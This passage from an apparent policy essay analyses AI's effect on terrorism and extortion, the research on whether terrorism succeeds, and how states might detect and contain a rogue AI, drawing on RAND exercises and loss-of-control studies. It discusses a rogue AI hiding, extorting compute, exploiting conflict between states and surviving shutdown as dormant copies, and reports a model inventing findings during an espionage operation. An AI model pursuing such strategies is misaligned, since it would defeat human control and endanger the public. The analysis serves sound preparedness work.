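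### More attacks or deadlier attacks

AI could add to the deaths from terrorism by making attacks more frequent or deadlier, and the heavy tail gives a rough way to compare the two. If AI doubled the number of deadly attacks from 2,000 to 4,000 a year without changing their severity, Clauset and Woodard's forecast probability of an attack the size of 9/11 within a decade would rise from 19–46 per cent to roughly 35–71 per cent.

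Now suppose that the number of attacks stayed the same but AI made large ones somewhat more common, so that *a* fell from 2.4 to 2.2. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share as deadly as 9/11 would roughly triple. A small drop in *a* can therefore matter more than a doubling of the number of attacks. It would also be much harder to notice, because telling 2.2 from 2.4 would take many years of data.

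In the CSIS paper, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI mainly to make less capable attackers a little more competent. They describe terrorist groups as conservative about technology, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the group. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. Many attacks also fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which AI can't remove. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

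This is mostly a forecast of more attacks. If the additional attacks followed the same power law as earlier ones, they would raise the chance of a very deadly attack. There is some reason to expect that they would, because Clauset and Gleditsch found the power law across groups of different sizes and levels of experience. But the extra attackers might mostly be individuals with no group behind them, and a smaller share of their attacks could well be very deadly.

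Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar conclusion about the Islamic State. They expect AI to make the most likely scenarios only moderately more severe, although it raises the severity of the worst ones. The group's supporters began experimenting with AI-generated propaganda in about 2023. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called using AI a religious duty, then withdrew the statement. The magazine's advice on using AI was mostly banal, and included asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest-fashion label.

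However, terrorists' clumsy early use of a technology is weak evidence of how well they will use it later. Broekaert and Clarke write that terrorists typically use a new technology badly at first, then improve with practice until they suddenly become effective. They quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early warnings about drones. Many analysts had imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, but the Islamic State adapted small ones.

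### AI in actual plots

Broekaert and Lucas Webber wrote in the title of a December 2025 article that AI use in terrorist plots and attacks had surged that year. The Hudson paper, from a few months later, describes the number of documented plots as small. Both can be true, since a surge from almost nothing may still leave few cases.

The known cases vary widely. Police in Las Vegas said a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. He shot himself, and seven other people had minor injuries. American investigators said a suspect in the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chatbot. The bomber died and four people were injured. In Vienna, Broekaert and Clarke report, police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State who had discussed violent fantasies with ChatGPT, but found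 no imminent plot.

A count of such cases would not measure how much AI had helped. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT, according to CSIS, but this doesn't show whether the attack would have failed without ChatGPT. More than a billion people now use AI, so it would turn up in more plots even if it made no difference to any of them. Investigators have also become more likely to look for AI use, and a suspect's chat history is often easy to find. But many foiled plots never become public, so the true number of cases could be much higher than the documented one.

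The 2025 cases are good evidence that attackers use AI, but very weak evidence of how much more dangerous it makes them. Comparing how often attackers with and without AI complete their plans, and how many people they kill, would give better evidence. No one seems to have enough cases to do this yet.

Chat records can also help prevent attacks, but only if someone acts on them. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations before a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, but Broekaert and Clarke say the company failed to respond appropriately. Models that people can download and run on their own computers leave no records with a company. CSIS counted 368,944 models that generate text on the website Hugging Face in May 2026. Most are much weaker than the best commercial systems, but a weaker model may be good enough for simple tasks.

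States can use AI to search for attackers too, though terrorists are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 500 of a country's 50 million adults are planning an attack, and a system identifies 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Investigators could use the system to rank leads they already had, but it would be a very poor basis for arrests.

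### Extortion and espionage

On the public evidence, criminals who work entirely online have gained more from AI than terrorists have. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a hacker who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money from at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Demands in that range to 17 victims would total between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but how much the hacker received is unknown.

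In an interview with The Verge quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person with AI agents could now do what might previously have taken a team of sophisticated attackers. This is a direct example of AI easing the limit that Sulmeyer identified, the difficulty of assembling enough experts. AI also reduces the need for accomplices who might talk. Anthropic benefits if the tool it sells looks capable, but it also had to admit that its safeguards had not prevented the crimes.

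The same report describes North Koreans who used AI to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government. Without AI, some could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English. North Korea previously needed to train people for years to do this work.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The AI exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

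The operation's state sponsor was not a resource-limited adversary and presumably had hackers who could have done the work. The operation still matters for smaller groups because most of the labour came from a commercial product that they could also buy. The models have improved greatly since then, as the results on simulated networks show, so their output probably needs less checking.

Online theft and extortion suit AI because nearly every step takes place on a computer and the criminal can tell whether it worked. An attacker who wants to kill people must do at least part of the work in the physical world, where a failed attempt may injure the attacker or bring the police. Theft and extortion are therefore better evidence of what AI adds to a small group's income and reach than of how many people the group could kill. Stealing from a hospital or an emergency service can endanger lives,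 but it is very different from an attack designed to cause mass deaths.

### RAND on extinction

The largest conceivable harm is human extinction. In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause it. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team assumed that an AI would try to cause extinction and asked whether it could succeed.

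Vermeer and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even a nuclear war involving every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or an extreme, deliberate change to the climate, but either would be immensely difficult to bring about, and neither could happen by accident.

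Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept operating after the people who maintained it had died. They think someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

The study gives stronger reasons to doubt extinction than to doubt catastrophe. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population, so a disaster that killed almost everyone would not count as extinction. An AI, or a human group using one, could also cause a disaster far worse than 9/11 without being able to survive the collapse of society, so the fourth requirement only protects against extinction.

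Many smaller attacks also require control of physical systems and human help, and how hard these are to get is a better reason to doubt a scenario than the number of people it would have to kill. Vermeer does not think the remaining risk justifies stopping AI development, because people value its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance. The last two would reduce the danger even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

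## Turning damage into political gains

An attack can kill people or cut off their electricity without changing who governs them or what the government does. A weak adversary can rarely force political change directly, so it depends on how other people react. A government may decide that a policy is no longer worth the trouble, or voters may turn against a peace process. Sometimes a government's response harms its own country more than the attack did.

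### Five strategies of terrorism

In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Kydd and Walter treat terrorist violence as a costly signal. Anyone can threaten to kill thousands of people, so a government has little reason to believe the threat. An attack is more convincing because a bluffing group would have been unable or unwilling to carry it out. Kydd and Walter describe five strategies, which differ in whom the group is trying to convince and of what.

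| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants the audience to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The opposing government | Keeping its policy will go on costing lives |
| Intimidation | The local population | The group can punish disobedience and the government can't prevent it |
| Provocation | Potential supporters | The government is brutal and they must resist it |
| Spoiling | The other side in peace talks | The moderates it is negotiating with can't or won't keep the peace |
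| Outbidding | The group's own community | The group is more committed than its rivals |

Attrition is the strategy closest to ordinary coercion. Armed groups in Palestine, Cyprus and Aden used it against Britain in the last years of its empire. Kydd and Walter expect it to work best against a state that has little at stake, can't easily retaliate and tolerates losses poorly. The first condition is Mack's asymmetry of interest. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, points out that all three conditions applied in Palestine. Britain was already losing interest because it was short of money after the Second World War and under American pressure, and the violence helped persuade it to leave.

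Intimidation works best where the state is weak. In Algeria in the 1990s, the Armed Islamic Group massacred thousands of people it suspected of changing sides, often in villages the army was trying to retake.

Spoiling peace talks is more feasible for a small group, since a little violence at the right time may be enough to destroy trust. In an earlier study by Kydd and Walter of a modest sample of civil wars, the two sides reached an agreement in 60% of cases without violence, but in only 25% of cases with terrorist attacks. Extremists may have been more active where talks were already fragile, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

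Outbidding may win no concessions. When Peru returned to elected government in 1980, the Shining Path took up arms to distinguish itself from left-wing rivals that had chosen to stand for election. This is an example of what Krause calls organisational success, and it helps to explain why groups continue attacks that seem to achieve nothing against the state.

These strategies explain how terrorism could work but not how often it does. Of the 42 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, 31 sought regime change, which few governments would accept just to stop a bombing campaign.

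### Pape's eleven campaigns

Kydd and Walter assert that terrorism "often works", relying partly on evidence from Robert Pape. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), Pape compiled data on 188 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001 and found that nearly all belonged to organised campaigns. In six of the eleven campaigns that had ended, the target government had moved towards the group's goals.

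In the clearest case, the United States and France withdrew from Lebanon after Hezbollah's 1983 attacks. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the troops could not stay and risk another such attack. In less clear cases, Israel partially withdrew from southern Lebanon, Gaza and the West Bank, the Sri Lankan government opened talks with the Tamil Tigers, and Israel released the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison.

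Pape wanted to know why terrorists had come to believe that suicide attacks work, so he counted any concession that they could reasonably credit to the attacks. That standard is too loose for measuring how often coercion succeeds. Israel freed Yassin to recover agents whom Jordan had caught trying to assassinate another Hamas leader, and Pape accepts that American and Jordanian pressure explains the release. Hamas's 1994 attacks may well have hastened Israel's withdrawal from parts of Gaza, but Israel had agreed to leave before the campaign began. It missed the deadline, Hamas struck inside Israel on 6 and 13 April, and the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw on 18 April.

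Eleven campaigns is also a small sample. Even if they were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 23 and 83 per cent. They are not independent, because ten of them targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Pape also cautions that the gains were modest and that more ambitious campaigns would probably fail.

### Abrahms's forty-two aims

Abrahms applied a stricter test in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He compared the stated aims of 28 groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organisations since 2001 with the outcomes. The groups had achieved three of their 42 aims, or 7 per cent. He counted partial successes and credited terrorism even where something else might have contributed. Adding four aims on which groups had made limited progress would raise the figure to 17 per cent.

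Two of the three successes were Hezbollah's, against the international peacekeepers in 1984 and against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon in 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka from 1990. The government's victory in 2009 reversed it, so only Hezbollah's two would count today.

Abrahms argues that the choice of target best explains which groups succeeded. Groups that mostly attacked military or diplomatic targets had 14 of the 42 aims and achieved three. Groups that mostly attacked civilians had the other 28 and achieved none. If targets made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling among the first 14 aims would be about 3 per cent. The evidence is weaker counting groups instead of aims, because only two groups succeeded. The chance of both being among the nine that mostly attacked military or diplomatic targets would be about 10 per cent if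 targets made no difference.

The groups' aims also mattered. All three successes involved territorial aims. Groups that mostly attacked military targets also pursued seven ideological aims, such as imposing communism or destroying Israel, and achieved none. Three successes are too few to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the aim.

Pape and Abrahms disagree partly about definitions. Both count Hezbollah's campaign against the peacekeepers as a success. The campaign's deadliest attack killed 241 American servicemen in their barracks. Pape calls this suicide terrorism, but Abrahms classes Hezbollah as a guerrilla group, and if terrorism means violence against civilians, the attack on the barracks was not terrorism.

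Abrahms tested the argument again in a 2012 article, using 125 campaigns. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, attacking civilians was still the strongest explanation for failure after he allowed for the strength of both sides and the scale of the group's aims.

### Rebels who did and did not use terrorism

A low success rate doesn't show that terrorism is a bad choice, since the same groups might have failed with any other method. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Page Fortna therefore compared terrorist and non-terrorist rebel groups in civil wars fought between 1989 and 2004. Almost all rebels kill some civilians, so Fortna counted a group as terrorist only if it attacked the public indiscriminately and systematically to influence a wider audience.

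Fortna judged rebel groups' success by how the war ended, counting victory or a negotiated settlement as better than defeat or fading away. Groups that used terrorism fought longer wars and generally had worse outcomes. Terrorism did less badly against democracies, but did not bring victory there either.

Groups that use terrorism may lose more often because weak groups are more likely to choose it. As a hypothetical example, suppose strong groups win 40 per cent of their wars and weak groups win 10 per cent, whatever their methods. If 80 of 100 weak groups and 20 of 100 strong groups use terrorism, groups that use terrorism win 16 per cent of their wars and those that don't win 34 per cent, even though terrorism has no effect on the outcome.

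Fortna dealt with this by first examining which groups used terrorism, then controlling for factors that might affect both that choice and the outcome, including the rebels' strength relative to the government. In the invented example, comparing groups of similar strength would make the gap disappear, but in Fortna's data the gap remained.

Statistical controls can account only for what researchers can measure. A group that turns to terrorism because it privately believes it is losing may look as strong in the data as a group that avoids terrorism. Fortna's comparison is therefore good evidence that terrorism rarely helps rebels win, but somewhat weaker evidence that it makes them lose.

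More worryingly, the political scientist Jakana Thomas reports that African governments between 1989 and 2010 were more likely to negotiate with rebels who committed more acts of terrorism, and tended to give them more concessions (quoted in The Dish's *Terrorism Works*, 2014). Thomas measured what rebels obtained in the months after their attacks, whereas Fortna measured how the war ended. Terrorism could therefore help rebels get negotiations without getting them a good settlement.

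Talks often fail to produce a peace agreement. Audrey Kurth Cronin's study of 457 terrorist groups found that fewer than 18 per cent negotiated, and only about a third of the talks produced an agreement. These figures imply that about 6 per cent of the groups reached one.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape | 11 suicide campaigns | Any significant move towards the group's goals | 6 of 11 |
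| Abrahms, 2006 | 42 aims of 28 groups | Full or partial achievement of a stated aim | 3 of 42 |
| Abrahms, 2012 | 125 campaigns | Government concessions | Worse for groups that attacked civilians |
| Thomas | African civil conflicts | Talks and concessions soon after attacks | Better for groups that used more terrorism |
| Fortna | Rebel groups in civil wars | How the war ended | Worse for groups that used terrorism |

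Terrorism against civilians seems to win some minor concessions and very few major ones. Fortna suggests that groups may keep using it because a longer war keeps the organisation alive.

### Extreme means and extreme aims

Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology. In the 1960s Edward Jones proposed that people infer someone's aims from the effects of their actions. A boy who notices that the room is quieter after his mother closes the door concludes that she wanted quiet. An attack on civilians causes death, fear and economic damage, so the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society, even if they have asked only for territory, and sees no point in giving it to them.

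A simple model shows why this would matter. Let *H* be the harm a government expects from further attacks if it refuses the group's demand, *V* the cost of meeting the demand, and *p* the probability that meeting it would end the attacks. Refusing costs *H*. Conceding costs *V* + (1 − *p*)*H*, because the attacks may continue anyway. Conceding is therefore cheaper only when

*V* < *pH*

Suppose the government would lose 50 units by meeting the demand. If *H* is 100 and *p* is 0.6, *pH* is 60, so the government should concede. If the group doubles the harm to 200 by attacking civilians, but the public's trust falls so far that *p* drops to 0.2, *pH* is only 40, so the government should refuse.

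Abrahms's main example comes from Russia. During the first Chechen war, in 1994–96, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to further fighting by about two to one. In September 1999 bombs in three places in Russia killed 229 civilians, mostly in blocks of flats, and the government blamed Chechens. Opinion then reversed. In principle, 71 per cent of Russians still supported trading land for peace, but they no longer trusted the Chechens to keep their word. In terms of the model, *p* had fallen but *V* had barely changed.

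Other events could also have changed Russian opinion, including the invasion of neighbouring Dagestan by fighters from Chechnya the month before. No one has definitively established who planted the bombs, but the public's inference about Chechen aims affected policy whether or not Chechens were responsible.

In a later article, Abrahms gives more examples from the fight against the Islamic State. The group said it had beheaded the journalist James Foley to stop American military operations in Iraq, but President Obama expanded them and extended them to Syria. Jordan increased its bombing after the group burned a captured pilot to death. These were first reactions, however, and attrition is supposed to work later, once the public has grown tired of a war.

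Evidence from Israel is harder to reconcile with the theory, since voters there apparently wanted both tougher leaders and less conflict. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that attacks around elections tended to increase support for right-wing parties, as Abrahms would predict. But Klor and Eric Gould found that local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, at least up to a level of violence that attackers rarely reached.

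The best-known apparent exception is Spain. Three days after the Madrid bombings of 2004, voters elected a party that had promised to withdraw from Iraq. The outgoing government had been losing support before the attack, and it angered many voters by continuing to blame ETA for the bombings. The attack probably influenced the result, but few attacks will be followed so soon by an election and handled so badly by the government.

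### Provocation and the wars after 9/11

An adversary that can't force a government to concede may still provoke it into a mistake that helps the adversary. Usually, the government attacks too many people while looking for a few, and some of the survivors join the group. Spanish repression of the Basques helped ETA in this way for years. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* distinguishes provocation, which improves a group's military position, from attrition, which improves its bargaining position. With a stronger military position, the group may eventually take by force what it could not negotiate.

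Kydd and Walter think provocation needs a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A very restrained government will not overreact, and one willing to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants. Democracies may be especially easy to provoke because their voters demand action but cannot see the most precise measures, such as infiltrating a cell.

The American response to 9/11 is the most expensive example. The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2021 that the wars that followed had cost the United States about $8 trillion, including interest, extra spending on homeland security and the future care of veterans. Fighting had directly killed around 900,000 people. About 7,000 of them were American service members, more than twice the number of people killed on 9/11. If the plot cost al-Qaida $500,000, the United States spent or committed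 $16 million for every dollar al-Qaida spent.

That ratio measures what the United States paid. It doesn't show how much of that al-Qaida caused, or what al-Qaida gained. The United States would almost certainly not have invaded Afghanistan in 2001 without the attacks, but their link to the Iraq war is much weaker. Iraq had no part in 9/11, and members of the Bush administration had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein before it happened. The attacks made the invasion of Iraq politically possible, but American leaders chose to invade, and other leaders might have chosen differently.

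Al-Qaida's intentions are also unclear. In November 2004 Osama bin Laden boasted that it had been "easy for us to provoke this administration" and that he was bleeding America towards bankruptcy. By then the United States had already invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, so he had good reason to present the invasions as his plan. In 1996 he had mocked the United States for leaving Lebanon and Somalia after losing soldiers there, which suggests that he expected it to retreat. Kydd and Walter think 9/11 was probably meant to serve both attrition and provocation. That is plausible, but if retreat and invasion would both have counted as success, it is hard to think of a response that would have counted as failure.

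Some groups probably plan for the state to overreact. The political scientist David Carter found that in Western Europe, terrorist attacks were more common where groups could expect the state to respond indiscriminately. This is a pattern in group behavior across many attacks, and it doesn't show what the planners of any one attack foresaw.

The invasion of Iraq helped al-Qaida recruit and raise money, according to a 2004 report that Kydd and Walter cite. But al-Qaida lost its sanctuary and many of its leaders in the war in Afghanistan. One of bin Laden's main demands was that American troops leave Saudi Arabia. They left in 2003, but by then many more were in Iraq. Abrahms counts the withdrawal as a limited success and al-Qaida's three other aims as failures. The United States did not go bankrupt either; its economy produced more than $20 trillion in 2021.

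### The assassination in Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife, Sophie. Princip belonged to a small team of young men whom officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped to arm. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later. Within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain had joined the war, which killed more than 15 million people.

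No other small group has set off so much destruction, but Princip's shots were only one cause of the First World War. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum 25 days later, after Germany had promised its support, and Russia then decided to back Serbia. Historians still disagree about how to divide the blame, but any of several governments could have prevented a general war. Franz Ferdinand's death also mattered because he had been a leading opponent of war with Serbia.

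Princip wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. He got roughly what he wanted through a war he had not planned, in which Serbia lost a huge share of its population. In December 1918, most South Slavs joined a new state that became Yugoslavia. Princip had died in prison that April, after telling a psychiatrist there that he could not feel responsible for the catastrophe.

The Sarajevo assassination is famous because a war followed, so it is a poor guide to what assassinations usually do. Between 1894 and 1901, anarchists killed a president of France, a prime minister of Spain, an empress of Austria, a king of Italy and a president of the United States, and none of the killings started a war. Relations between the states involved mattered far more than anything the killers did. The empress, Elisabeth, was Franz Ferdinand's aunt by marriage and her killer was Italian, but Italy was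 Austria's ally and no one in Vienna was looking for a reason to attack it.

### An adversary without credible demands

People who misuse AI can state a demand and keep or break a promise like any other group. AI might help them cause more harm, but in the model above that raises only *H*, not a government's confidence that conceding would end the attacks.

A rogue AI might make no demands, perhaps because it wanted to stay hidden, and then a government would have nothing to concede. If it did make demands, few people would be likely to trust it. It would have no record of keeping agreements, and a public that had seen an AI system kill people would readily conclude that it wanted to kill everyone. If *p* is zero, *pH* is zero too, and no amount of harm makes a concession worthwhile. A threat model in which a rogue AI causes blackouts until a government gives in therefore needs a reason for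 the government to expect that giving in would stop the blackouts.

Small demands are an exception. If *H* is 100 and *p* is only 0.05, the victim still gains by conceding anything it values at less than 5. Some exchanges also need little trust, because the victim can quickly check whether it got what it paid for. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers even though it had no reason to think well of them. A rogue AI might be able to extort money or computing time from companies in the same way, although investigators could try to trace each payment.

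Most of the other strategies suit a rogue AI badly. Outbidding requires a community whose support the AI could win. So does the usual form of provocation, since angry survivors of a government's overreaction would have no obvious reason to side with an AI. Intimidation might work on individuals, but they would also have to believe that obeying would keep them safe.

A rogue AI could still benefit if its opponents harmed or distracted themselves. A government that responded with mass arrests or false accusations might lose the public trust it needs to get information. But some overreactions would also hurt the AI. Shutting down a country's networks and data centres would do enormous harm to its people, but it would also take away the hardware that a rogue AI runs on.

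Conflict between states might help the AI more. Governments that suspected each other would share less information and be slower to shut down hardware together. They might also blame each other for what the AI had done, a danger that came up in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Attacks can be hard to attribute, as when experts disagreed about who had attacked Poland's energy sector. It is still uncertain who carried out the bombings that led Russia to war in 1999.

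The killings before 1914 suggest that such an attack would usually not start a war, and that the danger would be greatest when two states were already close to fighting. The same attack by a rogue AI could therefore be a manageable crime in one year and a catastrophe in another, even if the AI's abilities had not changed. Princip and bin Laden could not control what governments did next, and an AI system that needed one particular outcome would have the same difficulty. An AI that only needed its opponents to stop cooperating could benefit from many outcomes, though probably not from a war that destroyed the power stations and data centres it depended on.

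## How a state would respond to a rogue AI

A government under attack from a rogue AI would first have to work out that an AI was responsible. RAND explored how officials might handle that problem in its Robot Insurgency exercise, which it ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players acted as the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

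Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The players in the fourth session were all officials, but those in the other three were mostly researchers playing officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. No one knows who is responsible, but the players have to recommend a response. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents do not communicate, and no one knows their goals.

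### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

In all four sessions, the players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players wanted reliable attribution first, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

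Waiting for better evidence also does harm if the attack continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right response limits the total loss to 10 units and the wrong one leads to a loss of 100. Waiting a week identifies the culprit for certain but adds 20 to the loss, bringing it to 30. Acting now on a suspicion with probability *p* of being correct leads to an expected loss of 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is below 30 only if *p* is above about 0.78. A president who was 60 per cent sure should therefore wait. But if a week's delay added 60 instead of 20, any suspicion with more than a one in three chance of being right would justify acting. A fast and destructive attack can therefore make it reasonable to act on an uncertain suspicion, and a mistake about China would be most dangerous during such an attack.

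A week may also be optimistic. CERT Polska published its first report on the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy sector about a month later, and experts still disagreed about which part of the Russian state was responsible.

The players did find some steps that seemed useful whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. That term is slightly too strong for isolating a data centre, because hospitals or banks might depend on it.

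### What the players lacked

Many players thought the US government was not equipped to respond to such an attack.

| What the players wanted | Purpose | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of connected machines | Stop the agents spreading without switching everything off | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks | Identify the attacker and tell an accident from an attack | All four |
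| Means of counterattack | Damage or remove the rogue AI | All four |
| Backup systems for finance, food and health care | Keep people alive if the main systems fail | All four |
| A private channel to China | Coordinate against a rogue AI | All four |
| Secure communications | Organise a response if ordinary networks are compromised | One |
| Ways to deter other states | Stop them exploiting the crisis | Unclear |

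The government could not build most of this alone. The players noted that most AI experts work in private companies, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Many of the machines might also come from foreign manufacturers.

Some of the players' wishes conflicted. In every session, some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis, which would be difficult if the government was also isolating data centres. Players who discussed public messaging disagreed about what to ask civilians to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, and an adversary can gain from that kind of overreaction.

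The channel to China might be most valuable before anyone knew who was responsible. Chinese officials could use it to tell American officials that the attack had hit China too. A guilty government would say the same, so the Americans would need evidence they could check.

### The limits of a scripted crisis

RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already succeeded, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is feasible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control might happen, and say they emphasised it because the potential harm is so large. They set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, when nothing on that scale happened, and told players to assume that technology and world politics had not changed much.

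AI systems have since become much better at breaking into computer networks, which makes the start of the scenario more plausible than it was in 2025. To carry out the rest, the agents would still have to take over physical machinery in many countries and keep control of it while engineers tried to disconnect it. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, mostly because the script had let the agents spread so far.

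RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players recommended in the first could prevent it, and the exercise can't show which responses would have worked. Even the finding about attribution is partly a result of the design, because RAND hid the culprit and asked the players to discuss who it was. Their finding that the main responses to different culprits were incompatible is more informative. That problem would remain in a less extreme scenario, as long as China was a serious suspect.

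### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three of the most drastic options: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer considered only an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to the US government and to people in general. He chose options that the United States might be able to use quickly and without other countries' agreement.

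Using nuclear weapons against a rogue AI could harm people more than the AI. It might destroy the power grids, computers and communications that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. No one can know how well it would work without trying it. In one of Vermeer's rough examples, it would take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land.

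An internet shutdown would disrupt financial systems, public safety and critical infrastructure. The internet has no central switch, so the US government would have to gain control over many organisations, some of them abroad. Even then, a capable AI might still find ways to communicate. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

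Specialised AI tools could be more selective. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would search for copies of it and delete them. But these tools are speculative, and they might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning matter most. That conclusion does not cover every rogue AI, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Those measures would be much more useful against the small deployments that METR thought plausible in early 2026. A state's options therefore depend heavily on how far the AI has spread before anyone notices it.

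### Plans for smaller incidents

Governments are much more likely to face incidents below that level. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, plotted 12 scenarios from earlier research by severity and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm). Apollo based its scale, which runs from deviation to strict loss of control, on this graph.

Their practical advice covers what people can already control: where they use an AI system, what tools they give it and what they permit it to do. They chose these because researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. But they expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations towards giving AI systems wider permissions in more sensitive places. They also warn that a system with no harmful aims could still malfunction badly.

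Someone also has to decide when an incident has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for this decision, and that experts had not agreed on the best warning signs. It recommends regular drills, whistleblower protection and better tracking of computing resources, and suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

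*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to adversarial and accidental incidents. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, control breaks down for other reasons, such as several automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. "Circuit-breakers" suit accidents. These are automatic stops prepared in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A deliberate adversary can adapt, so Gruetzemacher proposes that officials escalate their response in steps.

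| Severity class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic stops and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | National emergency controls on networks and computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power and international action |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

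The two columns differ a great deal, so officials would need to know which kind of incident they were facing. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, which are likely to be among the hardest parts of a response. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted a way to tell accidents from attacks but did not have one.

In Gruetzemacher's plan, officials contain the AI, then neutralise it, and only then lift the restrictions, because lifting them too early could let dormant copies restart the crisis. This order is sensible, but Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might never be sure they had found every copy. A government could have to choose between continuing a very harmful shutdown and ending it on incomplete evidence. Recovery would also have to repair the damage done by the shutdown. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery partly by how quickly services returned and partly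 by whether the country still had a working government.

### When a shutdown is worth it

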